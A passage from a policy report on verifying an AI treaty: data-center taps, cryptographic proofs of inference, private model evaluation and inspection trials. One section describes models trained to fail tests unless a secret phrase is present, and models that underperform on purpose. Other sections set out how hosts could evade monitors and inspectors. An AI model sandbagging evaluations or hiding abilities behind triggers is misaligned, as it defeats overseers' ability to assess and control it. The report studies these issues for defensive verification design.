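The pattern of power use may also help identify the type of work. MIRI describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a version of the AI model Claude read records of power, memory use, clock speed and temperature, judged whether a chip was training a model or running one (inference), and estimated the model's size. The demonstration is a sensible start, but some of these readings usually come from the server's own software, which a host could alter. The more important test would use only meters the verifier had installed, while the operator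 tried to disguise training as inference by running dummy work or drawing power from batteries.

Other sensors could monitor for radio or acoustic signals that bypass the network taps. In MIRI's design, these sensors would send the verifier only an alarm.

### Amodo's tracker and the first pilots

Amodo's progress tracker, the Verification SitRep, found several deployment components behind schedule and no red-teaming of re-execution. According to Lucid Computing, the components graded "not on track" include the reporting of results and the security and installation problems described earlier.

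Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot in which the firm is combining network taps with a re-execution method called DiFR on a rack of H200 chips. DiFR feeds a finished reply back through the model, which is faster than generating it again word by word, and looks for differences too large to be rounding errors. The pilot could take re-execution from separate experiments to a working prototype, but it would reach the grade of funded red-teaming only if outsiders were paid to defeat it. Lucid Computing plans to develop its own re-execution systems for its partners' clusters and have those systems attacked there.

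A small pilot can be more informative than its size suggests. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that technical participants at a workshop became more interested in building small demonstrations because they could use off-the-shelf parts close to those a treaty would require. Such demonstrations would be less informative about installing thousands of taps or guarding a large building.

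### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that secret work may need to send out very little data. MIRI thinks that radio jamming and filters on power lines could keep hidden channels below a few kilobits per second. At 1 kilobit per second, sending out a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but sending out a 1,000-word plan for a cyberattack would take less than a minute. The taps could make it very hard to steal a model yet miss secret work whose result fits on a page. Memory wipes and accounting for chip time would have to catch that work inside the data center. The current gateway also doesn't stop hidden instructions from entering in users' requests.

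The enormous volume of traffic inside a cluster is another possible objection. For inference, MIRI proposes drawing the monitored boundary around a few hundred chips, so that the heaviest traffic stays inside and only requests, replies and files cross the taps. This works less well for declared training, which may use a whole cluster. The verifier would then need either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the internal cables that copy random samples of the light. Amodo is investigating whether optical splitters can copy these samples at the speeds those cables use.

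Governments and companies will also worry about their secrets. Commitments do not reveal the data directly, but the verifier could guess a short message and check whether it gives the same fingerprint. If each commitment covered a single word fragment, a computer could try all of the roughly 200,000 possibilities almost instantly. Cankaya and colleagues solve this by covering more text with each commitment. Encryption inside the data center is harder to handle. Cankaya reports that workshop participants saw a possible conflict with Security Level 5, a standard meant to protect AI systems from the most capable states. The gateway could fingerprint encrypted traffic, but the prover would have to keep the keys so that the sealed facility could read the traffic later.

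The sealed facility is the hardest part to reconcile with secrecy, because the verifier's own computers would handle the prover's weights and customers' data. MIRI says that even a few bits leaked from the facility could matter. It may be possible to guard three racks closely enough to prevent such leaks, but a government might still refuse to let them handle military work. If a treaty exempted that work, the exempt traffic would be an obvious place to hide a violation.

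### The next demonstration

The next test should combine traffic recording with re-running samples, and include hostile teams on both sides. Four racks of AI chips would serve ordinary requests for 82 days behind gateways running at full speed. A red team acting as the host would control all the servers' software. On 29 of the 328 rack-days, chosen in secret, it would run a forbidden job that used at least 1 percent of the rack's capacity and try to get the result out. Some jobs should produce a complete model and others a single page of text. A second team, acting as a dishonest verifier, would try to extract the host's secrets from the taps and the sealed facility.

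If the system caught all 29 jobs, the testers could be 95 percent confident that it would catch at least 90 percent of similar ones. If it also made no false accusation on the 299 honest rack-days, they could be equally confident that the false-alarm rate was below 1 percent per rack per day. At that rate, a site with 1,000 racks might still have up to ten false alarms a day, so the test should include the procedure for clearing an honest host. The teams should publish the results for large and small outputs separately, since a system that stops models from being stolen but misses one-page answers could support a rule on training but not one on how models are used.

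## Checking claims about a model without seeing its weights

Monitoring a data center can show what its chips did. Checking compliance with a rule against deploying untested models also requires facts about the models themselves, but a state will not hand over the weights. The verifier therefore has to work without seeing them, and how much it can learn depends on the claim it is checking.

| Claim | What the verifier can get |
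|---|---|
| This model gave this answer | A mathematical proof |
| This model scored this much on a test | A mathematical proof that covers the answers and the grading |
| The tested model is the deployed one | A proof for each deployed answer it checks, and statistical evidence about the rest |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Only evidence, however good the cryptography |

A high test score proves that a model is at least that capable, but a treaty that limits what models can do needs assurance that a model is no more capable than its score suggests. A test can't prove that a model lacks an ability, because it covers a finite list of questions and tools, and users might try others.

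### A private test, step by step

A test that protects both sides' secrets could run as follows.

1. The prover publishes a commitment to the weights, *W*.
2. The verifier writes the questions and a grading program, and publishes commitments to both.
3. The two sides jointly generate the random numbers that the model uses to choose among likely words.
4. A computer runs the model on each question and grades the answers.
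5. The verifier receives the score, with a proof or an attestation that the committed weights produced it.

Let *F* be the function that computes the model's answer to question *x*ᵢ with random number *r*ᵢ, and let *g* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score on *n* questions is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ *g*(*x*ᵢ, *F*(*W*, *x*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ))

The order of the steps matters. A prover who saw the questions before committing could submit a model trained to fail them. If the prover chose the random numbers alone, it could repeat the test until the model did badly. A verifier who could change the grading program afterward could produce any score it liked.

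The computation in step 4 could run in three ways.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave | Jointly guarded computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The prover | A protected processor | Both sides together |
| Does the prover see the questions? | Yes | No, unless someone breaks the enclave | No, unless the guarding fails |
| What the result depends on | Mathematics and correct software | The chip's secret key and physical protection | Guards and inspected equipment |
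| Extra computation | About 70 to 95 times the normal amount | Under 5 percent | Little or none |

With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover does the computation itself, so it has to read the questions. Because it could train its next model on them, the verifier would need new questions for every test. An enclave can keep the questions from the prover and the weights from the verifier. But researchers have forged attestations from current enclaves, so a prover who hosts the machine could fake the score or steal the questions, and a verifier who hosts it could steal the weights.

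The jointly guarded computer would be a small version of the neutral data center in the Oxford Martin plan. Besides questioning the model, inspectors could fine-tune it (train it a little further) or examine its internal workings there, which Scher and Thiergart think a good evaluation may require. An enclave would need complicated rules about which code to allow and what evaluators could see. However, the prover might bring the wrong model to the guarded computer, and checking the commitment would not help if the prover had committed to that wrong model.

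### How a proof covers billions of calculations

Running a model mostly consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, a method that lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding it up.

A toy example is the sum of *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + *y*, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1. The terms are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the total is 10. The prover claims 10 and sends 3 + 4*x*, the formula that results from adding over *y*. The verifier evaluates it at 0 and 1, getting 3 and 7, and checks that they add up to 10. It then picks a random number for *x*, say 5, where the formula gives 23. The prover must now show that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) is 23, and sends 11 + *y* as the formula for *f*(5, *y*). Its values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 12, which add up to 23. The verifier picks 7 for *y*, gets 18, and uses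 the prover's commitment to confirm that *f*(5, 7) is 18.

A prover who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula, such as 4 + 4*x*. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random *x* almost certainly leaves the prover with another false total to defend, and the last check exposes the false claim. A sum of 2^*n* terms takes only *n* rounds. For calculations that are not sums, the two sides agree on a table of allowed input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. The prover hides the weights by mixing random values into its messages.

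Proofs of this kind work with whole numbers, so recent systems avoid inexact rounding by converting the model to an integer version and proving what that version does.

### What proofs cost in late 2026

Until recently, proofs about large models took far too long. zkLLM (2024), the system on which MIRI based its fallback plan, needed 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. *DiFR* (2025), the paper on the re-execution method that Amodo is piloting, repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply with zkLLM would take about 18 days. That estimate was based on a separate proof for every token. Newer systems prove the whole reply at once, as Xia and colleagues explain, so the estimate is out of date.

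In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100. A request of 1,024 tokens produces a proof of about 19 megabytes, which takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. The prover must first commit to the weights, which takes 39 minutes and is enough for about 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

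Anthropic measured the speed itself, and in the main benchmark it checked only one generated token per request. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic also checked every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in speed.

The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system that can prove that 4,096 tokens came from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proofs cover complete replies, including the random choice of words, but they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights.

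| System | Weights in the largest model listed | Tokens proved per second | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2.6 | Now of historical interest |
| VerInf | 400 billion | 0.02 | Speed |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 3.9 | Covers only part of the computation |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 44 | Gradually reveals the weights |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 | The company has not published its code |
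| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | 110 | At most 1,024 tokens per request |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to proving a test score, because it shows that a committed model reaches a claimed result on inputs an auditor chose.

Memory can limit these proofs as much as time does, because a proof has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. FlashProve needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and a server with about 290 gigabytes. Sable used three-quarters of its GPU's 96 gigabytes for a proof of 16,384 tokens, even though it works through the model layer by layer and recalculates values it cannot store.

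At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, proofs for a 1,000-question test would cost roughly $64 and keep one GPU busy for about 26 hours, if each question and its answer fit within 4,096 tokens. The verifier would receive about 140 gigabytes of proofs and need a little over five hours to check them on one processor core. With 16,384 tokens per question, the cost would rise to about $275 and the GPU time to 4.6 days. Hiding the weights or testing a larger model would add to the cost and time, but a government could easily afford a test with short answers. Tests in which a model works for hours with software tools are not yet feasible, because they use far more tokens than these proof systems can handle.

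*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that keeps less secret. The prover commits to every step of a computation, which takes a few milliseconds, and then reveals the values along a path through the network. By comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. But the values revealed by the faster method include some of the weights, so a state could not use it often on a model it wants to keep secret.

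FlashProve's security argument is much stronger than proof-of-learning's. The developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that a false claim would almost never pass and that the protocol hides the weights. But they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the fast software match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. They also warn that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. Proof-of-learning lasted five months before anyone broke it, and FlashProve's code had been public for only a month at the start of December 2026.

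### Trials of private evaluation

The trials so far have used enclaves. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The pilot ran in an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions, so neither side used real secrets.

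A researcher first wrote the test program using mock versions of the model and the data. Both organizations then reviewed and signed the program, and the enclave ran it and sent the result only to that researcher. The process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the files and run the test. The participants, all on the same call, spent the rest of the time writing the program and agreeing to run it.

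Because the five questions and the model were public, neither side could learn anything important about the other's assets. In practice, the people involved had to handle a lot of technical detail and wanted something simpler, like the lock icon in a web browser. The outside researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues warn that larger groups of enclaves could leak secrets through the timing of messages between chips.

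OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later trial that involved real secrets. AVERI, an institute that studies how to audit AI companies, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions, and Singapore's AI safety institute then did the same. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers. The announcement gives no scores. NIST, the US standards agency, also plans to use OpenMined's software for private evaluations.

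The Gemini trial shows that at least one laboratory was willing to let outsiders test a secret model. It is weaker evidence that the same protection would hold against a hostile state. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the company under test had physical access to the hardware, and OpenMined describes no attempt to break the protection. A hostile state would have the same access and a stronger reason to cheat.

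### Linking the tested model to the deployed one

If the prover uses the same commitment in the test and in deployment, the verifier can compare the tested model with the deployed one. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an enclave could fingerprint the weights and software during the test and again in daily use. The verifier could also request zero-knowledge proofs of the deployed model's answers and check them against the commitment from the test.

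Proving every reply would take too much GPU time, because FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times as much as ordinary software does to process the same text. Proving one reply in 10,000 would add only about 1 percent to the site's GPU time. At a site that sends 10 million replies a day, that would be 1,000 proofs, enough for a 95 percent chance of catching an untested model that wrote 0.3 percent of the day's replies. The verifier would have to pick the replies after the site had sent them, and would need network taps or a similar record to check that the operator had not left any out.

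A strict check against the integer version can also reject replies when nobody has swapped the model. Ticong reports that Anthropic's researchers scored 192 replies from the ordinary version of the model, and none matched the integer version's top choice at every token, so a strict check would have rejected them all. FlashProve also offers a looser check, which tolerates some differences but does not establish how the operator produced the text.

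The operator could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer version to everyone. Solberg wrote software that runs the integer version about as fast as a common compressed version of the same model for one user, and at 79 percent of the compressed version's speed for 32 users at once. The integer version answered 81.8 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, compared with 83.2 percent for the original. A government might resist even this small loss in military systems.

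Developers also often change a model between an outside test and its release. Any change to the weights produces a different commitment, so the verifier could not tell a harmless correction from a new model from the commitment alone. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure record of changes that could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But a small change to the weights can add a dangerous skill, so the verifier would have to repeat at least some of the tests.

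### What perfect cryptography would leave open

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the United States and China could use these techniques to check a treaty without revealing their secrets, because each could be certain that the other had run the right program on the right data. Cryptography can provide that certainty about the program and the data the other side committed to, but it cannot show that the other side committed to the right model.

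A state with two models could submit the weaker one, run the test honestly and receive a valid proof of a low score. Comparing commitments would expose the switch if the stronger model answered requests at a monitored site, but not if it ran elsewhere. A secure proof of training, if someone developed one, could tie the submitted weights to a declared run. Records of chip use might also help, since a low score from a model that had used thousands of chips for months would look suspicious. Scher and Thiergart add that intelligence agencies might notice a much more capable model from its effects on the economy or the military, but they think its use for cyber operations or AI research could be hard to detect.

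A state could also submit the right model after training it to do badly on the test. For example, the model might answer dangerous questions correctly only when they contain a secret phrase. Keeping the questions hidden would not help, because the model would fail any question without the phrase. Scher and Thiergart warn that a model might also underperform on purpose without its developer's involvement.

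The main reply is to give evaluators more access. If the ability is still in the weights, further training might bring it out, and evaluators could try this on a jointly guarded computer. A demonstration could help show whether this works well enough. A red team would train dangerous abilities into some models in a set and hide them as well as it could. Evaluators would then try to find these abilities without knowing which models the red team had altered. Even a perfect result would apply only to the hiding methods the red team had used. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that evaluators have brought out everything a sufficiently advanced model can do.

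A test can miss an ability even when it is run honestly and the model does not deliberately underperform. Suppose a model fails in all 1,000 independent attempts to break into a secured network. The verifier can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is below 0.3 percent. But a model with a 0.3 percent success rate would have a 95 percent chance of getting in at least once in another 1,000 attempts, and a state with a large data center could easily make that many. The model might also do better with tools or instructions that the evaluators had not thought of, and some risks appear only when a model interacts with the outside world.

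MIRI suggests that evaluators might catch up if an international agreement slowed the development of new models. That is plausible, but it would not help states decide whether to sign the agreement. Until evaluators catch up, tests are more useful for a rule that takes effect when a model demonstrates an ability. If a treaty required states to withdraw any model that could break into a secured network, one verified success would show that the rule applied.

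## Running a trial inspection of an AI data center

Most of the methods described so far need people inside the data center at some point to examine the seals on the servers, guard the gateways on the network cables and check that the registered chips are in the racks. Nuclear experts have rehearsed comparable visits since the late 2000s, and an American smuggling case suggests how a dishonest host might prepare for one.

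### Nuclear rehearsals with mock warheads

A nuclear warhead is hard to inspect because the radiation that would prove it genuine also reveals details of its design. Rehearsals have relied on two methods to protect those details. Under managed access, the host escorts the inspectors, covers sensitive objects and decides where people may stand. If the host refuses a request, it has to offer another way to answer the agreed question. The second method is an information barrier, a measuring device that keeps its readings inside a closed box and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail.

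Britain and Norway began working on both in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state that was dismantling a bomb, and British specialists played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the bomb's nuclear material. The following year, in Britain, the Norwegians played the inspectors. The exercises suggested that managed access can work between a nuclear-armed state and one without such weapons if both sides negotiate the details beforehand.

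The two countries also designed and built an information barrier, a box that measured gamma rays and lit a green or a red lamp. The host had to be sure that the box leaked nothing, and the inspectors that nobody had rigged the lamp to turn green. Designing the box jointly allowed each side to check it for itself. In 2017 the United States and Sweden joined them for Letterpress, a mock inspection at a British air base.

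France and Germany tried a different arrangement in the NuDiVe exercises at the Jülich research center in 2019 and 2022. The inspectors stayed outside the room while the host dismantled a mock warhead. They searched the room before and after, and checked whatever went in or out for radiation. Network taps around a group of AI chips work similarly, since the verifier monitors the boundary without observing what the host does inside.

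In 2023 UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, ran an experiment in verifying that no nuclear weapons were stored at a former missile site in Menzingen, Switzerland. Confirming that a container holds no warhead is easier than confirming that a warhead is authentic, because there are no warhead secrets to protect. A simple radiation detector may be enough.

These exercises used stand-ins for warheads, so they did not test whether their information barriers and shielding rules could protect a real weapon's secrets. The partners were also on good terms and wanted the procedures to work. A hostile host might substitute a fake, stall the inspectors while staff moved something, or argue over every request. The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment involved rivals and real bombs, but each host set off its explosion for the visitors to measure.

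A company can lend a hall of working servers for a trial inspection much more easily than a government can lend a warhead, so a data center trial could use real equipment and real secrets from the start.

### Replica servers in the Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to it: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the final user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The fullest public summary of the charges is *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S.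 Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive Super Micro's own compliance team. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say Sun and a broker later prepared some of the same replicas for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. The two men allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates this second staging to December 2025 and reports that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer.

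Avellar and Grunewald recount the indictment's allegation that one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports another allegation, that Sun supplied photos and videos of the replicas to a compliance auditor who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that the Southeast Asian company had paid for.

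The alleged scheme was large enough to matter for a treaty. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the $50,000 per chip that IAPS's figures imply, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips. The real number was probably lower, because servers have other expensive parts, but even half as many would match the 5,000-chip violation used as an example in earlier sections. If the buyers had put those chips straight into a three-month training run, the run would have been finished, or nearly finished, by the August audit, four months before the government inspection.

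Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. He made the plea in a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and as of October Chang had not appeared in court. The judge set a trial date of 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw pleads not guilty to Nvidia smuggling charges*. Later that month, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as not established in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

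Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme happened broadly as described, but the details of the staging come from the indictment, and Liaw disputes the charges against him.

### What a powered-on challenge adds to a label

A bigger sample would not have caught replicas like these, because *p*, the chance of recognizing a fake in the earlier sampling formula, was close to zero. If nine out of ten boxes contained a replica, two boxes picked at random would include at least one with 99 percent probability, but an inspector who only read the stickers would have accepted it, along with every other box in the warehouse.

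Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should compare the credentials of the people they meet with a list submitted in advance, look for signs that somebody has moved the labels, and check that the equipment works. They suggest first screening chips by serial number, then confirming the result by having a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically.

For that test, the inspectors would switch on the server and have each chip sign a random number, as in a location check. The signature must come from the chip listed for that position, and a replica with no chip inside could not produce one. Servers in storage need the same test, so the inspectors would have to bring a power supply and unpack some boxes.

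A more careful cheater could fit the replica with a small computer that passes the random number over the network to the real chip in another country and returns the chip's answer. Inspectors could prevent that by unplugging every network cable, connecting the server only to their own tester, and shielding it from radio signals.

The host could also extract the keys from real chips, as researchers have done with some server processors, and load them into a cheap device that signs in their place. The inspectors could respond by also setting a large calculation that depends on the random number. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, eight working chips would finish a task of 8 × 10^17 operations in 100 seconds, while a single chip would need 800 seconds. A power meter on the server's cable would give a second indication, because eight chips at full load draw several kilowatts.

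Together, these checks would show that the right amount of computing hardware is present during the visit, but not that it was there the week before, since the host could have borrowed it from another building.

### An inspection from the agreed question to the report

Suppose a site is declared to hold 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, stacked five to a rack in 250 racks. The inspection begins when the two governments agree on the question it should answer, long before anyone travels to the site.

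Inspectors could verify that the site holds the declared working chips and no others, or try to find out what the chips have been used for. The chips' use matters more to a treaty, but establishing it takes logs, network taps and re-execution over many months. Inspectors can verify which chips are present in a day or two without reading any of the host's data, and on the same visit they can check that nobody has tampered with the taps. A state's claim that a hall contains no AI chips would be simpler still to verify, because inspectors could open the servers and look, much as in Menzingen, without knowing what software runs on them.

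The host then declares its inventory. Krawec suggests a report that covers chips, host processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems, which the operator would send confidentially to the verifying body. The nuclear equivalent also states where each item is and what has changed since the last report. Existing American records would not be enough. According to Avellar and Grunewald, export filings show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many are on site today. Overseas data centers in one US licensing program must keep inventory logs, but they report only every six months, and a forbidden training run might take half that time.

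The host could hand over the full hardware list, or a commitment to the list and then only the entries that the inspectors pick. A commitment hides the site's layout, but the full list lets the verifier compare serial numbers with manufacturers' sales records and notice a chip that appears at two sites. Those checks seem worth the loss of secrecy, since a hardware list reveals much less than the weights or the users' data would.

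The parties next need rules for what the host may shield from inspectors. The host might cover screens, remove customers' names from the racks and keep visitors out of unrelated halls. A fixed list of what the host may hide prevents arguments on site, but the parties will not foresee everything. Letting the host decide case by case, as under managed access, allows it to use secrecy as an excuse to delay. A workable compromise is a fixed list plus a right to refuse access to anything else, provided the host offers another way to answer the inspectors' question within an hour.

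Neither side will want to rely on a tester that the other has supplied, so they could build a batch of identical testers together. Each would be an information barrier that shows only a green or a red light for each server. The inspectors would pick one at random to use on site and leave it there afterward so that it could not carry secrets out. They would pick another at random to take home and dismantle. If the host had rigged half the batch, the inspectors would have about an even chance of taking home a rigged tester on the first visit, and the chance of having taken at least one would rise with each further visit.

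Inspectors can test fewer servers if they pick them individually instead of by rack. Suppose the host has replaced three racks with replicas, which frees 120 chips. If the inspectors pick racks at random and test every server in them, they need 158 racks, or 790 servers, for a 95 percent chance of finding a replica. If they pick individual servers at random, they need only 227, wherever the host has put the replicas. Both plans would take them to about 158 racks, so picking servers doesn't show them more of the hall. Both sides should contribute to the random numbers used for the selection, and the host should learn which servers were picked only after its list is final and its loading doors are under guard.

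At ten minutes per server, four teams could challenge 227 servers in under ten hours. The tests would use about 300 chip-hours, roughly 0.1% of the site's daily capacity. The disruption might be greater, because a large training job can stop when one of its servers drops out. The host could lose less work by saving the job's progress just before the visit, or the parties could agree to test each server during its scheduled maintenance. Testing during maintenance would suit the operator better, but a cheater would know in advance when to have the real chips in place.

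While some inspectors test servers, others would trace cables to find network links that bypass the taps, and measure power to find electricity going to undeclared rooms. Tracing every cable is thorough, but it is slow and reveals how the operator connects its machines. Inspectors could instead trace only the cables that cross the walls of the hall, which is probably enough to establish which chips are present. Suppose each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts. The declared site should then draw about 14 megawatts at full load. If the building draws 20, the extra 6 could run about 4,300 more chips. Inspectors would have to measure the actual draw, because many data centers have spare supply lines that usually carry no power.

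Some servers will fail the test because of hardware faults, even if the operator is complying with the treaty. A study at an American supercomputing center, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, found that operators replaced about 0.45 percent of Nvidia A100 and H100 chips per year because of faults. At a site with 10,000 chips, that is 45 a year. If each repair took two weeks, one or two broken chips would be awaiting repair at any time, and about a quarter of inspections would select one by chance. A single failure would therefore be weak evidence of a violation, but half a dozen would be hard to explain as breakdowns.

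The inspectors could report each failure immediately as a violation, or seal the server and give the host a short time to repair it or show the maintenance record. Sealing is fairer and has little downside if nobody can touch the server in the meantime. The inspectors should not let the host swap in another chip until they have the faulty one, since a working replacement would not show what was there before.

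Avellar and Grunewald propose a final report that lists the serial numbers checked, the discrepancies and the host's explanations, supported by timestamped photographs. That suits an exporter checking a customer, but an inspected state might accept photographs only if its own staff took them at the inspectors' direction and both sides reviewed them before they left the building. A one-line pass-or-fail report would protect secrets best, but it would leave the verifier's government with little evidence to persuade others that a violation occurred. A short standard form signed by both sides, with any disputed evidence sealed in a jointly guarded safe, would keep the evidence available without releasing it.

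### Video checks and random returns

Visits take many staff, so Avellar and Grunewald also consider ways to check chips remotely. Their ratings are judgments, not test results.

| Method | Cost | Intrusion | Effectiveness | How a host might stage it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | High, mostly labor | Invasive | High | Replicas, moved labels, impostors among the staff |
| Fixed cameras | Lower than a visit | Relatively invasive, only for setup | Medium | A synthetic or substituted video feed |
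| Video walkthrough directed by the auditor | Lower than a visit | Relatively invasive | Medium | Real video of replica servers |
| Random return of chips | No travel to the site, but secure storage and trained staff | Relatively invasive | High | A different chip with the right serial number |

Avellar and Grunewald give visits a high rating, even though they cite the Super Micro case as an example of how a host can fake one. The rating is reasonable for a visit that includes a powered-on challenge, but too generous for one in which inspectors only read labels.

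Video has a similar weakness. Avellar and Grunewald worry that AI systems could replace a live feed with a synthetic one. They propose that the auditor give unpredictable instructions, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. This would expose a recording and make a live fake harder to produce, but it would not expose genuine live video of a replica. In the warehouse case, the images the auditor allegedly received showed real objects. The auditor could ask the staff to run a cryptographic challenge on camera, but would struggle to rule out a hidden cable passing the challenge to a chip elsewhere.

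Fixed cameras can record what happens between visits. The warehouse footage shows why this is useful, since it allegedly caught the preparations rather than the finished display. For a treaty, the cameras would have to belong to the verifier or to both sides. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using cameras that sign their footage and placing each in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one is recorded by the other. They also mention a laser system from nuclear safeguards that detects movement across a boundary, which would force a cheater to deceive two kinds of sensor at once. However, cameras built to the standards of nuclear inspectors are not for sale, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the best commercial model they found stamps its footage with time and place.

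In a random return, the verifier names a chip by serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby embassy or trade office by an established courier. Staff there check that the chip is genuine and send it back. Meeting the deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. But a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes only about four hours, so a smuggler who could find the right chip quickly might still deliver it in time. Many simultaneous requests would make that harder.

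Avellar and Grunewald expect returns to add only a small fraction to the number of chips that operators already replace, but the increase depends on how many chips are sampled. At the rate found in the supercomputing study, a country with 500,000 chips would replace about 2,250 a year. Returning 300 chips every three months would add 1,200 a year, an increase of more than half. Avellar and Grunewald propose a reserve of spare chips to limit the disruption.

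For a treaty, the larger problem is that a state would probably break the rules on its own territory. A chip from a secret data center 50 km away could easily reach the embassy within a day. Delivering it would prove that the state controls the chip, but not that the chip had been in the declared rack. To show that, the host would have to produce the chip within minutes for an inspector already at the site. A government might also refuse to reinstall a chip that a rival had held for several days, for fear of tampering.

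Avellar and Grunewald suggest using timed replies as the routine check, video as occasional support, and visits for exports that are risky or look suspicious. That order makes sense for an agency with few staff and many small customers to check. Between rival states, visits would have to be routine, because the other two methods depend on equipment that a state could interfere with when no inspectors are there.

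### A trial with planted violations

A useful trial would give the host team violations to hide and a reason to hide them well. Sixty visits over a year, spread across several working data halls, would be enough to learn a good deal. Neutral umpires would secretly choose the number of visits on which the host team cheats, between 20 and 40, and the inspectors would not learn their results until the year was over. The host team would earn a bonus for every violation the inspectors missed. The inspectors would earn a bonus for every violation they found and lose more than that for each false accusation.

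The host team could use any of these tricks:

- replica servers with genuine labels
- older chips in place of the declared ones
- devices that relay the challenge to a chip elsewhere or sign with an extracted key
- servers borrowed from another hall for the day
- working servers that are missing from the inventory
- a network cable or power line that leads out of the declared area
- an impostor among the staff, or an escort who stalls while others move equipment.

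The pass mark should allow for bad luck, because a sample designed for 95 percent detection will sometimes miss a violation even if every test works perfectly. Suppose the umpires choose 30 violations, each affecting 15 of a site's 1,250 servers, and require the inspectors to find at least 26. A method that catches 95 percent of violations would pass about 98 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for one that catches only 70 percent. A pass would therefore be about 33 times as likely with the better method. The umpires should publish the results for each trick separately, since a team that finds every replica might never notice a hidden cable.

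The remaining 30 visits would be honest and would support a weaker conclusion. Even if the inspectors made no false accusations, the true rate could still be almost 10 percent per visit. A treaty that covered hundreds of sites would need a much lower rate, which only longer use could establish.

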